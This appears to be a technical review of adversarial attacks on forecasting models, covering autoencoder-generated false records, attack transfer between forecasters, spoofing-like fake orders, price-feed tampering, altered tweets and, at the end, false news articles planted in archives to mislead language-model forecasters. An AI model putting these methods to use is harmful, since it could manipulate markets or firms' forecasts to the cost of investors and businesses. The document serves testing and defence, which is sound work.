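For a forecaster, the most useful version of this test starts with an ordinary attack on the inputs. The tester records how far the hidden features at each layer move relative to their normal spread. A layer where the movement suddenly grows is a good place to look for the cause of a large forecast error. The tester still has to measure the size of the problem from the forecast itself, because hidden features can move a long way without affecting the output.

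### Realistic false records

Changing a sales figure from 100 to 102 leaves it plausible, but one small change can make a sequence of events impossible, such as a bank approving a loan before the customer applies. Generative models are a way to avoid such mistakes. Image researchers use them for a similar purpose, most recently in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026).

In *Generating Realistic Adversarial Examples for Business Processes using Variational Autoencoders*, Stevens, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2024) attacked models that predict how an unfinished business process will end. They used eleven event logs, covering loan applications at a Dutch bank, building permits in five Dutch municipalities and sepsis cases at a Dutch hospital. The four models were logistic regression, random forest, XGBoost and an LSTM. Each predicts a binary outcome, such as whether the bank accepts a loan, so none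 forecasts a number.

A variational autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a sequence of events and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of several latent numbers. The method then draws a random point from the normal distribution they describe, and the decoder turns that point into a sequence. Training favours accurate reconstruction and keeps the latent numbers close to a standard normal distribution, so that nearby points should decode into similar sequences. Stevens and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each outcome.

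Latent sampling draws many points from the original record's own distribution, decodes them, and keeps the candidate closest to the original in latent space. It doesn't need the predictor's parameters. The gradient-steps attack needs them because it follows the predictor's gradients through latent space until the prediction changes. It is designed to stay close to the starting point. Stevens and colleagues could run this second attack only on the LSTM.

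The other six methods first replace the last event, three events or all events. Three of them stop there, and the other three then pass the altered record through the autoencoder. The table gives the share of predictions that each method changed across all logs, and the average number of edits it made to the loan records, which had about 31 events each.

| Method | Predictions changed | Edits to a loan record |
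|---|---|---|
| Last event | 12.17% | 1.0 |
| Three events | 13.83% | 3.0 |
| All events | 38.05% | 29.4 |
| Last event, then autoencoder | 45.00% | 31.1 |
| Three events, then autoencoder | 50.08% | 31.1 |
| All events, then autoencoder | 49.04% | 31.1 |
| Latent sampling | 50.17% | 31.1 |
| Gradient steps (LSTM only) | 33.17% | 16.0 |

Latent sampling has the highest success rate, but the number of edits suggests that the autoencoder caused most of the changed predictions. On the loan records, all four methods that used the autoencoder without gradients changed 66% of predictions with about 31 edits, whether they first replaced one event, replaced all of them or only drew a random point. The autoencoder seems to have rewritten almost the whole record each time. The study doesn't report how often predictions change when the original records are encoded and decoded without any attack, but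 a tester could measure this. If the rate is close to 66%, the attack added almost nothing.

A small distance in latent space also did not guarantee a small change to the record. On the loan records, the gradient-steps attack stayed slightly closer to the original in latent space than the attack that replaced three events (0.0066 against 0.0071), but it made 16 edits instead of 3. Stevens and colleagues point out that a sensitive decoder can turn a small latent shift into a large change in the record. Results also varied widely between processes. Gradient steps changed 53% of the LSTM's predictions on loans and 45% on sepsis cases, but only 4% on building permits.

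### Does the true outcome stay the same?

These success rates count every changed prediction as a mistake, which is correct only if the true outcome stays the same when the record changes. Stevens and colleagues call this condition the label invariance assumption. They try to satisfy it with the separate autoencoders, since a record that the accepted-loan autoencoder produces should still look like an accepted loan.

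However, the same record may also look like a rejected loan application. Suppose a decoded sequence occurs in 2% of accepted applications and 8% of rejected ones, and the two outcomes are equally common. The bank then rejects four out of five applicants with that sequence, so a model that switches its prediction to "rejected" makes the better prediction. After 31 edits to a record of 31 events, there is little reason to assume that the original outcome still applies.

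In an artificial task, a tester can check the assumption directly. In the six-category experiment, the true category is the one whose inputs have the largest sum. Stevinson and colleagues recalculate the sums after each attack and count the attack as successful only if the network's answer changes and the true category does not. A tester of forecasters could do something similar with simulated sales, where the rule that generates demand is known.

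With real data, the assumption holds if the outcome responds only to the events a record describes, but it can fail if the outcome responds to the record itself. Customers don't look at a shop's sales database, so a false entry there leaves tomorrow's demand unchanged, at least until the shop acts on the forecast. The clean forecast is then a reasonable reference, as it was in Zhang and colleagues' attacks on pretrained forecasters. But a loan officer reads the application record before deciding, so a false entry there can change the outcome. If a supplier enters a false promotion in a shop's promotion calendar, demand stays the same unless the shop advertises it, in which case demand may rise.

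The assumption fails completely if the tester treats a decoded window as a month that could have happened. Different past sales can mean different future demand, so the forecast should change, and nobody knows by how much. Such a window is useful for finding odd behaviour, but the change in the forecast does not measure error.

### Decoded records for a sales forecaster

The basic procedure can also be used on numerical forecasters. A tester can train an autoencoder on windows of a retailer's past data, search its latent space for a point that changes the forecast, and decode that point into a false history. Success rates measured on classifiers do not apply to these forecasters, because a small change can flip a classification that was close to the boundary between two outcomes, whereas the harm from a sales forecast depends on by how many units the attack changes it.

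Decoding is probably most useful when several columns have to agree. A false promotion with no rise in customer counts might look suspicious, and an autoencoder trained on all the columns would tend to change them together. For a single column of sales, simple rules may be enough, such as requiring whole numbers and a fixed total.

The closest method for numerical series is *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and Rusanova, 2026), which trains a generative model to output a harmful change in one pass, without computing new gradients for each series. Its attacks were about as effective as strong existing ones and took less time to generate. But the model generates only the change, which the attacker then adds to the original data, instead of decoding a new record. There is therefore no particular reason to expect the altered series to be realistic.

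A decoded history can also require more access than the attacker has. Thirty days of sales with four covariates contain 150 values, and the decoder may change all of them, but a supplier who can write only to the promotion calendar controls 30. The tester should therefore restore the other 120 to their true values and run the firm's usual data checks on the result before computing the forecast.

Suppose the clean forecast is 100 units. Encoding and decoding the original window without an attack changes the forecast to 103, and the search finds a decoded window that raises it to 109. After the tester restores the values that the supplier can't reach, the forecast is 102. The supplier's attack therefore raises the forecast by 2 units. Reporting 9 units would include both the autoencoder's errors and changes that the supplier couldn't make.

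## Checking whether an attack on one model works on another

An attack transfers when a perturbation computed on one model also affects another. An attacker who can't access a firm's forecaster may train a surrogate, attack that instead, and feed the resulting false data to the firm. A tester therefore needs to know how much of the attack's effect carries over to the firm's model. If an attack transfers to many models, the same false data can lead many firms to make the same mistake on the same day.

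### A table of sources and targets

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, compared several kinds of classifier in a table. Each row was a source, the model used to compute the attack, and each column was a target, the model that received the altered images. Each entry gave the share of altered images that the target misclassified. For forecasters, an entry can instead be the increase in error or how many units the forecast moves.

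The entries mean little without two comparisons. On the diagonal, the source and target are the same model, so those entries show how much harm an attacker with full access could do. An extra row for random noise of the same size shows how much harm the changes would do if they weren't designed to cause it.

The thirty-day forecaster has 20 weights of 0.1 and 10 of −0.1. Suppose a second forecaster has weights of the same size, but their signs match the first's on only 24 days. With a budget of 2, the attack on the first forecaster raises its forecast by 6 units, as before. The same false figures raise the second forecast by 0.2 units for each of the 24 matching days and lower it by 0.2 for each of the other six, so it rises by 0.2 × (24 − 6) = 3.6 units.

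| Changes computed on | Effect on first forecaster | Effect on second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | +6 | +3.6 |
| Second forecaster | +3.6 | +6 |
| Neither (random noise, typical size) | ±1.1 | ±1.1 |

The attack keeps 60% of its effect on the second model and is still more than three times as strong as typical noise. Two unrelated forecasters would match on about 15 days, so an attack on one would affect the other no more than noise does. With fewer than 15 matches, the attack would push the second forecast in the opposite direction to the one intended.

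The tester should use the whole budget when computing each attack. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that very small changes could fool the image classifier they were computed on but transferred poorly to other classifiers.

### Why attacks carry over

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for small changes limited by their L2 norm. Applied to a forecast instead of a classifier's loss, it is

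movement of target ≈ ε · ‖g_target‖ · cos θ,

where g_target is the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the gradients of source and target. The first two factors give the effect of a direct attack, so the cosine is the share that transfers. In the thirty-day example the cosine is 18/30, again 0.6. Under a max-norm budget with weights of different sizes, the share depends on how much of the target's total weight lies on days where the signs match, so a mismatch on one heavily weighted day can matter more than several on minor ones.

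Random noise of the same length as the attack typically moves the target by ε‖g_target‖/√n, where *n* is the number of inputs. By the formula, the transferred attack therefore moves the target √n · cos θ times as far as noise does, or about 3.3 times as far for thirty inputs and a cosine of 0.6.

This may help explain a result that seems to conflict with the theory. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of five large image classifiers were nearly at right angles to each other, yet 61% to 95% of the images altered to fool one classifier also fooled another. These classifiers take about 150,000 pixel values, so even a cosine of 0.05 between gradients would make an attack about 19 times as strong as noise. The changes to the images also averaged about 23 on a scale of 255, which is probably too large for a formula based on slopes at the original image to be accurate. Against a forecaster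 with thirty inputs, an attack with a cosine of 0.05 would be weaker than noise.

Two models can have similar gradients because they share training data, but models trained on separate samples can also be alike. Papernot and colleagues split a set of handwritten digits into five parts and trained a separate model on each. At least 49% of attacks transferred between neural networks trained on different parts, and more than 94% between logistic regressions, which are close to linear and so tend to end up with similar weights. Demontis and colleagues trained the surrogate on different digit images from the target's, and only a fifth as many, and the attacks did similar damage.

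The models shared the pattern that predicts the answer. In a cold country, electricity demand rises as the temperature falls, and any accurate load forecaster has to learn this. An attacker who reports falsely warm temperatures will probably lower all these models' forecasts. Much the same is true of weekly cycles in sales. An attack that exploits a quirk of one network has no such reason to transfer to another.

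Demontis and colleagues found that simpler, more strongly regularised surrogates gave better evasion attacks. A complex surrogate has many irregularities, and the attacker's search can settle on a change that harms the surrogate only because of one of them. For poisoning, the best surrogates were usually about as regularised as the target. Target models with larger gradients were more vulnerable, whichever surrogate the attacker used. Demontis and colleagues compare complexity and gradient size only between models trained with the same learning algorithm.

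In a feature-level transfer attack, the attacker disturbs the source model's internal features instead of only its final output, hoping that other models compute similar features. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) review such methods for images in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*. They conclude that changes to basic features, such as edges and textures, transfer better than changes that exploit one model's decision boundaries. In a forecaster, the equivalent of a basic feature might be its representation of the weekly cycle. To test whether feature-level attacks transfer between forecasters, one could search for the allowed change to the data that moves the source's features furthest relative to their normal spread, then run the other forecasters on the altered data and record how far their forecasts move.

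### Transfer between forecasting networks

Mode and Hoque published an early table in 2020 showing how well attacks made on one forecasting model work on others. They trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and a GRU on a household's power use and on Google's share price. They then attacked each model with two methods, one that takes a single large step and one that takes 200 small steps. The table gives the percentage increase in root mean squared error under the 200-step attack, and its diagonal shows attacks tested on the model they were made for.

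| Attack computed on | CNN, power | LSTM, power | GRU, power | CNN, stock | LSTM, stock | GRU, stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 25.9 | 18.7 | 18.1 | 35.2 | 24.1 | 23.4 |
| LSTM | 16.9 | 22.9 | 11.2 | 18.6 | 27.2 | 16.4 |
| GRU | 16.5 | 11.7 | 21.7 | 19.7 | 16.3 | 28.9 |

Attacks designed for the convolutional network did 81% to 89% as much harm to the recurrent networks as direct attacks did. Between the LSTM and the GRU, which have similar designs, the figure was only 51% to 60%. Similar design is therefore a poor guide to how well an attack transfers. Liu and colleagues also found that attacks on image models did not reliably transfer better within one family of networks than outside it.

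These percentages probably overstate the danger. Mode and Hoque's budget was 0.2 on normalised data, perhaps a fifth of each input's range, and they didn't test noise of that size. The attack also used the true future value. But their one-step results show that attacking a model directly can miss a more harmful change. On the share price, the one-step attack computed on the convolutional network raised the LSTM's error by 16.9%, while the one computed on the LSTM itself raised it by 12.9%.

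Su and colleagues provide much newer tables for four forecasters: FreTS, which applies simple layers to the series' frequencies; SegRNN, a recurrent network; TimesNet, a convolutional network; and iTransformer. The table shows the percentage increase in mean squared error that their own attack causes on electricity-use data. The attack gives each reading a single false value.

| Attack computed on | FreTS | SegRNN | TimesNet | iTransformer |
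|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreTS | 15.5 | 12.9 | 5.4 | 17.5 |
| SegRNN | 13.2 | 14.8 | 6.9 | 16.6 |
| TimesNet | 5.4 | 4.2 | 24.2 | 7.6 |
| iTransformer | 7.8 | 5.6 | 0.1 | 55.6 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 0.6 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 0.7 |

The last row, for Bayesian optimisation, can substitute for the missing noise test. This rival attack gave almost the same results whichever model Su and colleagues ran it on, so its changes to the inputs seem to have depended little on the model. Those changes may have been smaller than the 10% budget allowed, in which case noise that used the full budget would do somewhat more harm.

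Attacks built on FreTS and SegRNN transfer best, and each raises the other model's error almost as much as a direct attack does. Attacks built on other models have little effect on TimesNet, although a direct attack raises its error by 24.2%. The attack built on FreTS raises iTransformer's error by 17.5%, which is the largest transferred increase in the table but less than a third of the direct attack's effect. A tester therefore needs to know both how much a transferred attack raises the error and how that compares with a direct attack.

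Averaged over all pairs of models, transferred attacks raised the error less than direct attacks did: 6.5% versus 10.9% on electricity-transformer data, 8.0% versus 25.7% on electricity use, and 2.1% versus 9.5% on road traffic. But on the electricity-transformer data, attacks made for FreTS and SegRNN raised iTransformer's error by 9.9% and 10.6%, more than the 8.1% from attacking iTransformer directly.

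On the traffic dataset, the attack from TimesNet reduced SegRNN's error by 2.7%, while the Bayesian changes, which had little to do with any model, reduced it by 3.8%. For some reason, changes of this kind made SegRNN more accurate on that dataset, so the 2.7% reduction doesn't show that the attack backfired. The attack was slightly more harmful than the Bayesian changes because it reduced the error by less.

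The gap between direct and transferred harm is widest when the attacker can falsify each window separately. The one-step attack raised TimesNet's error on traffic by 86%, but the same altered windows raised the other three models' errors by only 0.2% on average. Su and colleagues' attack raised TimesNet's error by 15.5% and the others' by 0.9%. It adds up gradients across windows, which probably cancels some peculiarities of the network it was computed on. The false values it computed on different models also looked alike when plotted, whereas those from an older attack did not.

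All four models learned from the same training data, so an outsider with other data might do worse.

### From networks to trees

Many firms forecast with boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. None of the forecasting studies discussed here tests whether attacks on neural networks transfer to boosted trees. A tree's forecast is constant between thresholds, so it has no useful gradient, but an attack computed on a neural network can still push an input across a threshold.

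In experiments by Demontis and colleagues, random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, were easy to mislead with attacks that slightly changed almost every pixel in an image of a digit. For example, one tree checked whether a pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Forests were much more robust when classifying phone apps, because the attack could change only a few features and so didn't affect many of the trees. By the same reasoning, small false figures spread over all thirty days may mislead a boosted-tree forecaster more than a few large ones, if they are big enough to cross the trees' thresholds.

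A January 2026 study by Hsain and colleagues is more recent but less direct. They altered photographs to fool a neural network, reduced the photographs to counts of edge directions, and gave those counts to older types of classifier, including a decision tree. The classifiers lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their original accuracy. The one-step attack always reduced accuracy more than the many-step attack, perhaps because the longer search fitted the changes too closely to the source network. But Mode and Hoque's many-step attack transferred better than their one-step attack in every pair, so a tester should try both.

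The size of these falls is hard to interpret. The classifiers were already weak, with accuracies of 23% to 41% on held-out images from ten classes. For the attack test, Hsain and colleagues trained and tested the classifiers on the same photographs. A nearest-neighbour classifier easily recognises a photograph it has already stored, and even random changes could spoil the match. They compared clean images with attacked ones but did not test images with random noise.

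The missing transfer test takes little work for a forecasting model. The tester uses a neural network to compute false sales histories, then runs the boosted trees on them and, for comparison, on histories with random noise added. The test doesn't require a gradient from the trees.

### Do targeted attacks transfer?

With images, getting a model to give a particular wrong label is much harder than getting it to give any wrong label. When Liu and colleagues aimed for a chosen label, the attack worked on the source model every time, but other classifiers gave that label only 0% to 4% of the time. One reason is that the classifiers had 1,000 labels to choose from, but each used at most 21 across a flat slice of altered versions of one image. Altering an image enough to lose its correct label is easy, but two models may then give it different wrong labels.

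A forecast of one number can only go up or down. In the thirty-day example, an attacker who wants any change and one who wants a higher forecast can therefore use the same false figures, and 60% of the movement transfers in both cases. The finding from images therefore doesn't apply to the direction of a forecast. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence for this from real load data. Their surrogate attack moved the hidden model's forecasts in the direction they chose. When they chose to lower forecasts, the attack led to power cuts on almost as many simulated days as an attack that queried the real model.

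An exact value is harder to transfer. The attacker aims for 106, but the second forecaster gives 103.6. An attacker who knew that 60% of the shift transfers could use a larger budget to make up the difference, but learning that figure requires seeing the target's forecasts.

Attacks that aim for a particular forecast shape over several days may transfer worst, because the share of the effect that transfers can differ from day to day. For example, an attacker who wants to move stock from Sunday to Monday might use false data that raises the source model's Monday forecast by 5 units and lowers its Sunday forecast by 5. If 60% of the effect transfers for Monday and 20% for Sunday, the target model's forecasts change by +3 and −1. The shop then orders 2 extra units over the two days, although the attacker wanted the total to stay the same. The transfer tables above cover only untargeted attacks,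 so a tester worried about a particular shape has to measure how well it transfers.

### Keeping the model secret

Keeping a model secret forces an attacker to make larger changes to the data, but it doesn't prevent the attack. If an attack designed on a surrogate model has 60% of its effect on the real one, the attacker needs a budget of about 3.3 units a day instead of 2 to move the forecast by 6. The shop's software in the earlier example flags only changes of more than 15 units, so it would miss both attacks.

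An attacker who can query the forecaster may not need a surrogate. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) notes that load forecasters often run on secure platforms that hide the model, so it estimates the slopes from queries and changes only the inputs with the largest slopes. Queries can also help to train a surrogate. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues sent 800 queries to each of two commercial classification services and trained logistic regressions on the answers. Attacks on these surrogates made Amazon's service misclassify 96% of images and Google's 89%. Those services are long out of date, but limiting queries is still a sensible precaution. Other attacks, including some on state-space forecasters, need no knowledge of the model.

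Chen and colleagues needed only historical data with the same inputs as the real forecaster's to train their surrogate. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) reports success with the same test on the same Swiss load, so it adds little independent support. Load and weather records are often public, but a retailer's sales usually are not, and keeping them private may protect the retailer more than hiding the network's design. The tester can check this by training a surrogate using only what a supplier or rival could obtain and adding the result as another row in the table.

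### Several models in one firm

Averaging several forecasters reduces the effect of an attack only to the extent that they differ. When the two thirty-day forecasters are averaged, the six mismatched weights cancel to zero and the other 24 stay at ±0.1, so the worst change of 2 units a day moves the average by 4.8 instead of 6. An attacker who knows only the first model can still cause the full 4.8, because the false figures that move the first forecast by 6 also move the second by 3.6. If the signs matched on only 15 days, the worst case would fall to 3, but two accurate forecasters of the same sales are unlikely to differ that much.

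Papernot and colleagues tested an ensemble that took a majority vote among a neural network, logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. Attacks designed against only the logistic regression fooled the ensemble 44% of the time. Attacks from other models fooled the neural network by itself at most 38% of the time, so adding weaker models increased the worst-case success rate of attacks.

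The attacker can use an ensemble too. Liu and colleagues computed attacks on four image classifiers together and tried them on a fifth. The fifth gave the attacker's chosen label for 11% to 46% of images, compared with at most 4% for attacks computed on a single classifier. The changes to the images were about a third larger, which may account for part of the improvement. Untargeted attacks on the ensemble needed smaller changes than those on a single classifier, and the fifth classifier still labeled at most 6% of images correctly. A tester should therefore include a row for an attack computed on several surrogates at once.

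### Many firms using one model

When firms use the same pretrained forecaster with the same weights, anyone who downloads those weights can compute an attack on the shared model directly, without relying on transfer from another model. But the firms' data differ, and an attacker can't easily break into many separate sales databases, so the danger is in inputs that the firms share, such as a weather service or a feed of competitors' prices.

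Suppose a false weather feed makes each of 100 shops order 6 units too many, for a total excess of 600. If the shops used different forecasters and 60% of the effect transferred, the excess would be about 360. Independent random errors of 6 units per shop would mostly cancel, leaving a typical total error of 60. The total excess matters to a supplier or a trader who anticipates the orders, even if no single shop loses much.

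These figures assume that the same false weather has the same effect in every store. In a deep network, the effect depends on each store's sales history, so the attacker needs one change that works on many input windows at once, like the universal perturbations that researchers have tried on trading models. A firm can test its exposure by applying one false weather series to all its stores and comparing the total change in orders with the sum of each store's worst-case change.

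Choosing different pretrained models might reduce the shared risk, but the studies discussed here don't measure by how much. Zhang and colleagues attacked six such models. Their black-box attacks queried each one directly, and they report no results on transfer between models. Attacks might transfer if developers train their models on overlapping public series, which would make the gradients more alike. But some models sort values into bins and others process them in blocks, so a change that affects one may be lost in another. Firms that adapt the same model to their own data start from identical weights, so until tests show otherwise, it is reasonable to assume that attacks on the original transfer well to the adapted versions.

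Many of the weights are public, so a firm can fill in this part of the table itself by testing its current forecaster, the previous release and any backup model. A backup is of little use during an attack if the same false data misleads both it and the main forecaster.

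## Attacks on forecasters in financial markets

Every trader sees the same prices and much of the same news, so forecasters at different firms share many of their inputs. Outsiders constantly add to those inputs by placing orders and posting messages. Researchers have attacked market forecasters through orders, price feeds, social media posts and news articles. All the experiments below replay past data, in which prices don't react to the attack, so they measure changes in forecasts better than financial losses.

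### Fake orders

An exchange's order book lists the unmatched offers to buy and sell a share, with the number of shares offered at each price. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) attacked models that used the order books of Ford, General Electric and Nvidia. Every hundredth of a second, they averaged the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices, weighted by the number of shares at each. A model took in one minute of these averages (6,000 values) and predicted whether the average would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds.

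An attacker can change the average price of open orders, weighted by shares, without trading. If traders are offering to buy 1,000 shares at $8.99 and to sell 1,000 at $9.01, the average is $9.00. An extra offer to sell 100 shares at $9.01 raises it to about $9.0005.

Goldblum and colleagues considered three ways to measure the size of such an attack. The first is its cost, the change in the value of the attacker's cash and shares over the minute. Excluding fees, this averaged less than $1 because few trades happen in a minute and prices rise about as often as they fall. A limit on cost would therefore have allowed almost any attack, so they instead set a $100,000 limit on the second measure, the capital the attacker would need if every order went through. They also reported the third, the attacker's orders as a percentage of all the shares on the order book.

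The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts. The random orders had a budget of more than $2 million.

| Stock and model | No attack | Random orders | Attack | Average capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7 | 34.4 | 16.7 | $26,808 |
| Ford, feed-forward network | 36.6 | 33.1 | 7.2 | $24,055 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4 | 37.3 | 21.8 | $10,340 |
| Nvidia, feed-forward network | 35.7 | 34.4 | 27.6 | $49,556 |

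Guessing would give 33.3% accuracy, so these models had little skill even before the attack. The attack could push accuracy far below that because the attacker knew the right answer and steered the forecast away from it. The attacker also saw the whole minute of data in advance and had the model's parameters. Goldblum and colleagues themselves call this combination entirely unrealistic.

Their second attack is closer to something a trader could do. It uses one fixed sequence of orders, a, chosen to minimise

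Σ loss(f(xᵢ with a added), target) + γ · size(a),

where each xᵢ is a different minute of past data, the target is the forecast the attacker wants, and γ sets the penalty for large orders. Because the sum covers many different minutes, the sequence should also work on minutes the attacker has not seen. The next table shows how often it did on Ford's later data. Each figure is the percentage of correct forecasts that switched to the attacker's target, with orders that made up about 1% of the shares on the book.

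| Orders computed on | Linear | Feed-forward | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 9.5 | 23.8 | 31.2 |
| Feed-forward network | 11.9 | 36.1 | 40.5 |

The LSTM was the most robust to attacks that used its own gradients, but it was the easiest to fool with orders computed on another model. Its apparent robustness was probably due to gradient masking, as with TimeMoE. The study doesn't report how often random orders would have produced the target forecast in this test, which matters because models with accuracy this close to guessing may change their forecasts easily.

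The computed orders resembled spoofing, in which a trader fakes supply or demand by placing orders they mean to cancel. For example, the attack placed sell orders, then buy orders, then more sell orders to make the model forecast a fall. The United States banned spoofing in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Goldblum and colleagues warn that computed orders may be harder to detect than a person's.

The replay doesn't include the reactions of other trading programs, which in a real market would see the fake orders within a fraction of a second and change their own. These reactions could also reverse the study's finding that Ford's cheap, heavily traded shares were easier to attack than Nvidia's. Nvidia was hard to attack partly because one share cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, so the attacker could change the average only in coarse steps. But other traders' orders change fastest in heavily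 traded shares, so the planned orders may be out of date before the attacker has finished placing them.

### One false pattern, used for six weeks

An attacker who controls a price feed can mislead a forecaster without trading. In *Taking Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2021) studied an attacker who alters prices on their way from a broker to a trading program, leaving the true market price unchanged. The attacker could be a dishonest broker or an intruder.

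Nehemya and colleagues attacked three networks, one feed-forward, one convolutional and one recurrent. Each network used a 25-minute window of prices to predict whether a share would rise or fall over the next five minutes, and was correct about two thirds of the time. The researchers computed a single pattern of false price changes from 120 windows in early January 2018, then added it to windows from the following six weeks. The changes were about 0.02% of the price, or 3.6 cents on shares averaging $141.

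With the pattern added, the networks predicted a rise for more than 92% of windows on average. They would probably have predicted a rise for about half of the windows without it. Another of the study's measures seems to be the share of forecasts that changed, which was 40% to 44% with the pattern and 16% to 18% with random changes of the same size.

A trading day has 78 five-minute periods, so a share that typically moves by 1% a day moves by about 0.11% in five minutes (1% divided by the square root of 78). The false change of 0.02% is nearly a fifth of the movement the network is meant to predict.

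The attack was least effective in the week of February 2 to 8, when the market fell sharply. The attacker had computed the pattern in a calm market, and the pattern could not always make the model forecast a rise when prices were falling so steeply.

A pattern computed on one network worked almost as well on the other two, which predicted a rise for 93% to 95% of IBM and Apple windows. However, all three networks shared their training data and the code that turned prices into features, and the networks of two competing firms would probably have less in common.

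Nehemya and colleagues also retrained a network on data that included altered examples. When these made up 40% of the data, the share of forecasts that followed the attacker fell from over 90% to about 70%, but accuracy on clean data fell from almost 70% to a little under 60%. A simpler protection is to compare prices from several brokers, though extra feeds cost money and small timing differences between them can look like tampering.

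The networks in both studies are old and small. The reusable attacks are still worth replicating in tests because they don't require the attacker to know tomorrow's prices.

### Changing the trend

Traders often care less about the exact price in a forecast than about its direction. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, therefore attacked the slope of the forecast. The search minimises

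loss = c · e^(−t·d·m),

where m is the slope, t is +1 for an attacker who wants a rising forecast and −1 for one who wants a falling forecast, and c and d are positive constants. A slope in the wrong direction makes the loss grow quickly. One version of the attack measures the slope from the first forecast day to the last, and the other uses the line of best fit through all of them.

Luszczynski attacked N-HiTS, a network that samples a series at several rates. The network was trained on data from 360 large US companies and used 100 days of prices to forecast the next 20. The attack targeted its forecasts for 72 other companies and changed each daily price by up to 2% of the share's median price.

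| Attack | Average error | Slope, first day to last | Slope, best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.034 | 0.022 |
| Standard many-step attack | 3.38 | 0.035 | 0.024 |
| First-to-last slope, up | 2.26 | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| Best-fit slope, up | 2.49 | 0.054 | 0.050 |
| Best-fit slope, down | 2.71 | 0.016 | −0.005 |

The standard attack raised the average error by 57% but hardly changed the trend, while the first-to-last attack doubled the slope and raised the error by only 5%. The first-to-last attack is more harmful to a trader who buys whatever the model expects to rise, so ranking the attacks by error alone would be misleading in that case. Even with a limit of 0.5%, the first-to-last slope rose from 0.034 to 0.044.

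Luszczynski measured these slopes over a 200-day series made by averaging overlapping 20-day forecasts. No trader would see that series on any one day, so the effect on a single 20-day forecast could be quite different. The study also doesn't compare the attack with random changes or simulate trading. The attacker needs the model's gradients and must alter months of past prices. Luszczynski suggests that malware in the forecasting software could do this, but malware with that much access could replace the forecast itself.

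A separate network trained to tell altered price histories from real ones did little better than guessing, with 52% accuracy on the first-to-last attack and 56% on the best-fit attack. For the first-to-last attack, it correctly identified only 28% of one class and about 76% of the other. The paper doesn't make clear which class was which, so the detector either missed nearly three quarters of the altered histories or raised false alarms on nearly three quarters of the real ones. It reached 93% accuracy on price histories generated entirely by a model, because those histories all looked alike.

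### One word in a repost

Some stock forecasters also use social media posts as input. An attacker can't edit other people's posts but can repost them with a comment. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) added to the data a single repost of a genuine tweet, with one word replaced by a near-synonym. They tested three models on tweets and prices for 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. The models were StockNet, which had served as a comparison for Adv-ALSTM, and two others that used a GRU and an LSTM.

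The attacker has to pick a tweet, a word in it and a replacement. These yes-or-no choices have no gradient, so Xie and colleagues temporarily let each one take values between 0 and 1, followed the resulting gradient, and kept the highest-scoring choice. The better of their two search methods reversed 16.8% of StockNet's correct forecasts, compared with 4.5% for a randomly chosen change. The figures were 16.4% and 5.1% for the GRU model, and 19.7% and 11.9% for the LSTM model. Altering more words or more tweets helped the attack only slightly.

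They then simulated an investor who starts with $10,000, buys the shares that StockNet expects to rise, and sells them a day later. After about two years, the investor had 75% of the money left without the attack and 43% with it. The study describes the difference as a 32% additional loss, meaning 32% of the starting capital, or $3,200. The attack more than doubled the loss, from $2,500 to $5,700. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* gives slightly different balances, $7,000 and $3,800, but the same difference.

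No investor would keep using a strategy that lost a quarter of its money even without an attack. Xie and colleagues also attacked only forecasts that would have been right, which a real attacker could not identify beforehand. If the trading simulation did the same, it overstates the loss an attack would cause. The simulation also doesn't show how an investor would do if words were changed at random. IBM Research says trading firms probably don't use these academic models directly, though their own may be similar enough to share the weakness.

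### Planted news

Newer forecasters use a language model that searches for news, reads it and gives a probability or an expected return. In two 2026 studies, researchers planted false articles in private copies of news archives for such systems to find, and published nothing on the web.

A small perturbation, such as replacing a word in a post with a synonym, should leave the meaning and therefore the forecast unchanged. A false article differs because a report of an invented $2.5 billion fine should change the forecast of anyone who believes it. The forecaster's error is to treat the article as true. No norm measures how large a change the article makes to the input, so the attacker's budget is better stated as the number of false articles and the kinds of outlet that would carry them.

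Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested three forecasters built on small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used 500 questions with known answers, on subjects from cryptocurrency to sport, and an archive of 17.4 million articles. For one forecaster, a single planted article flipped 56% of the forecasts that had been on the opposite side of 50% from the attacker's target, and ten articles flipped 89%. In one case, five articles raised the forecast probability that Tether, a cryptocurrency company, would become insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%.

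False claims do not explain all of this effect. Running the same forecaster again moved 12% of forecasts across the threshold, and adding five balanced articles moved 17% to 30%, depending on the direction. The forecasters were also poor even before any attack. Lu and Zhang score them by the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect. The best forecaster scored 0.184 without an attack, worse than the 0.127 it would have scored by answering 15% to every question. With five planted articles, it scored 0.372.

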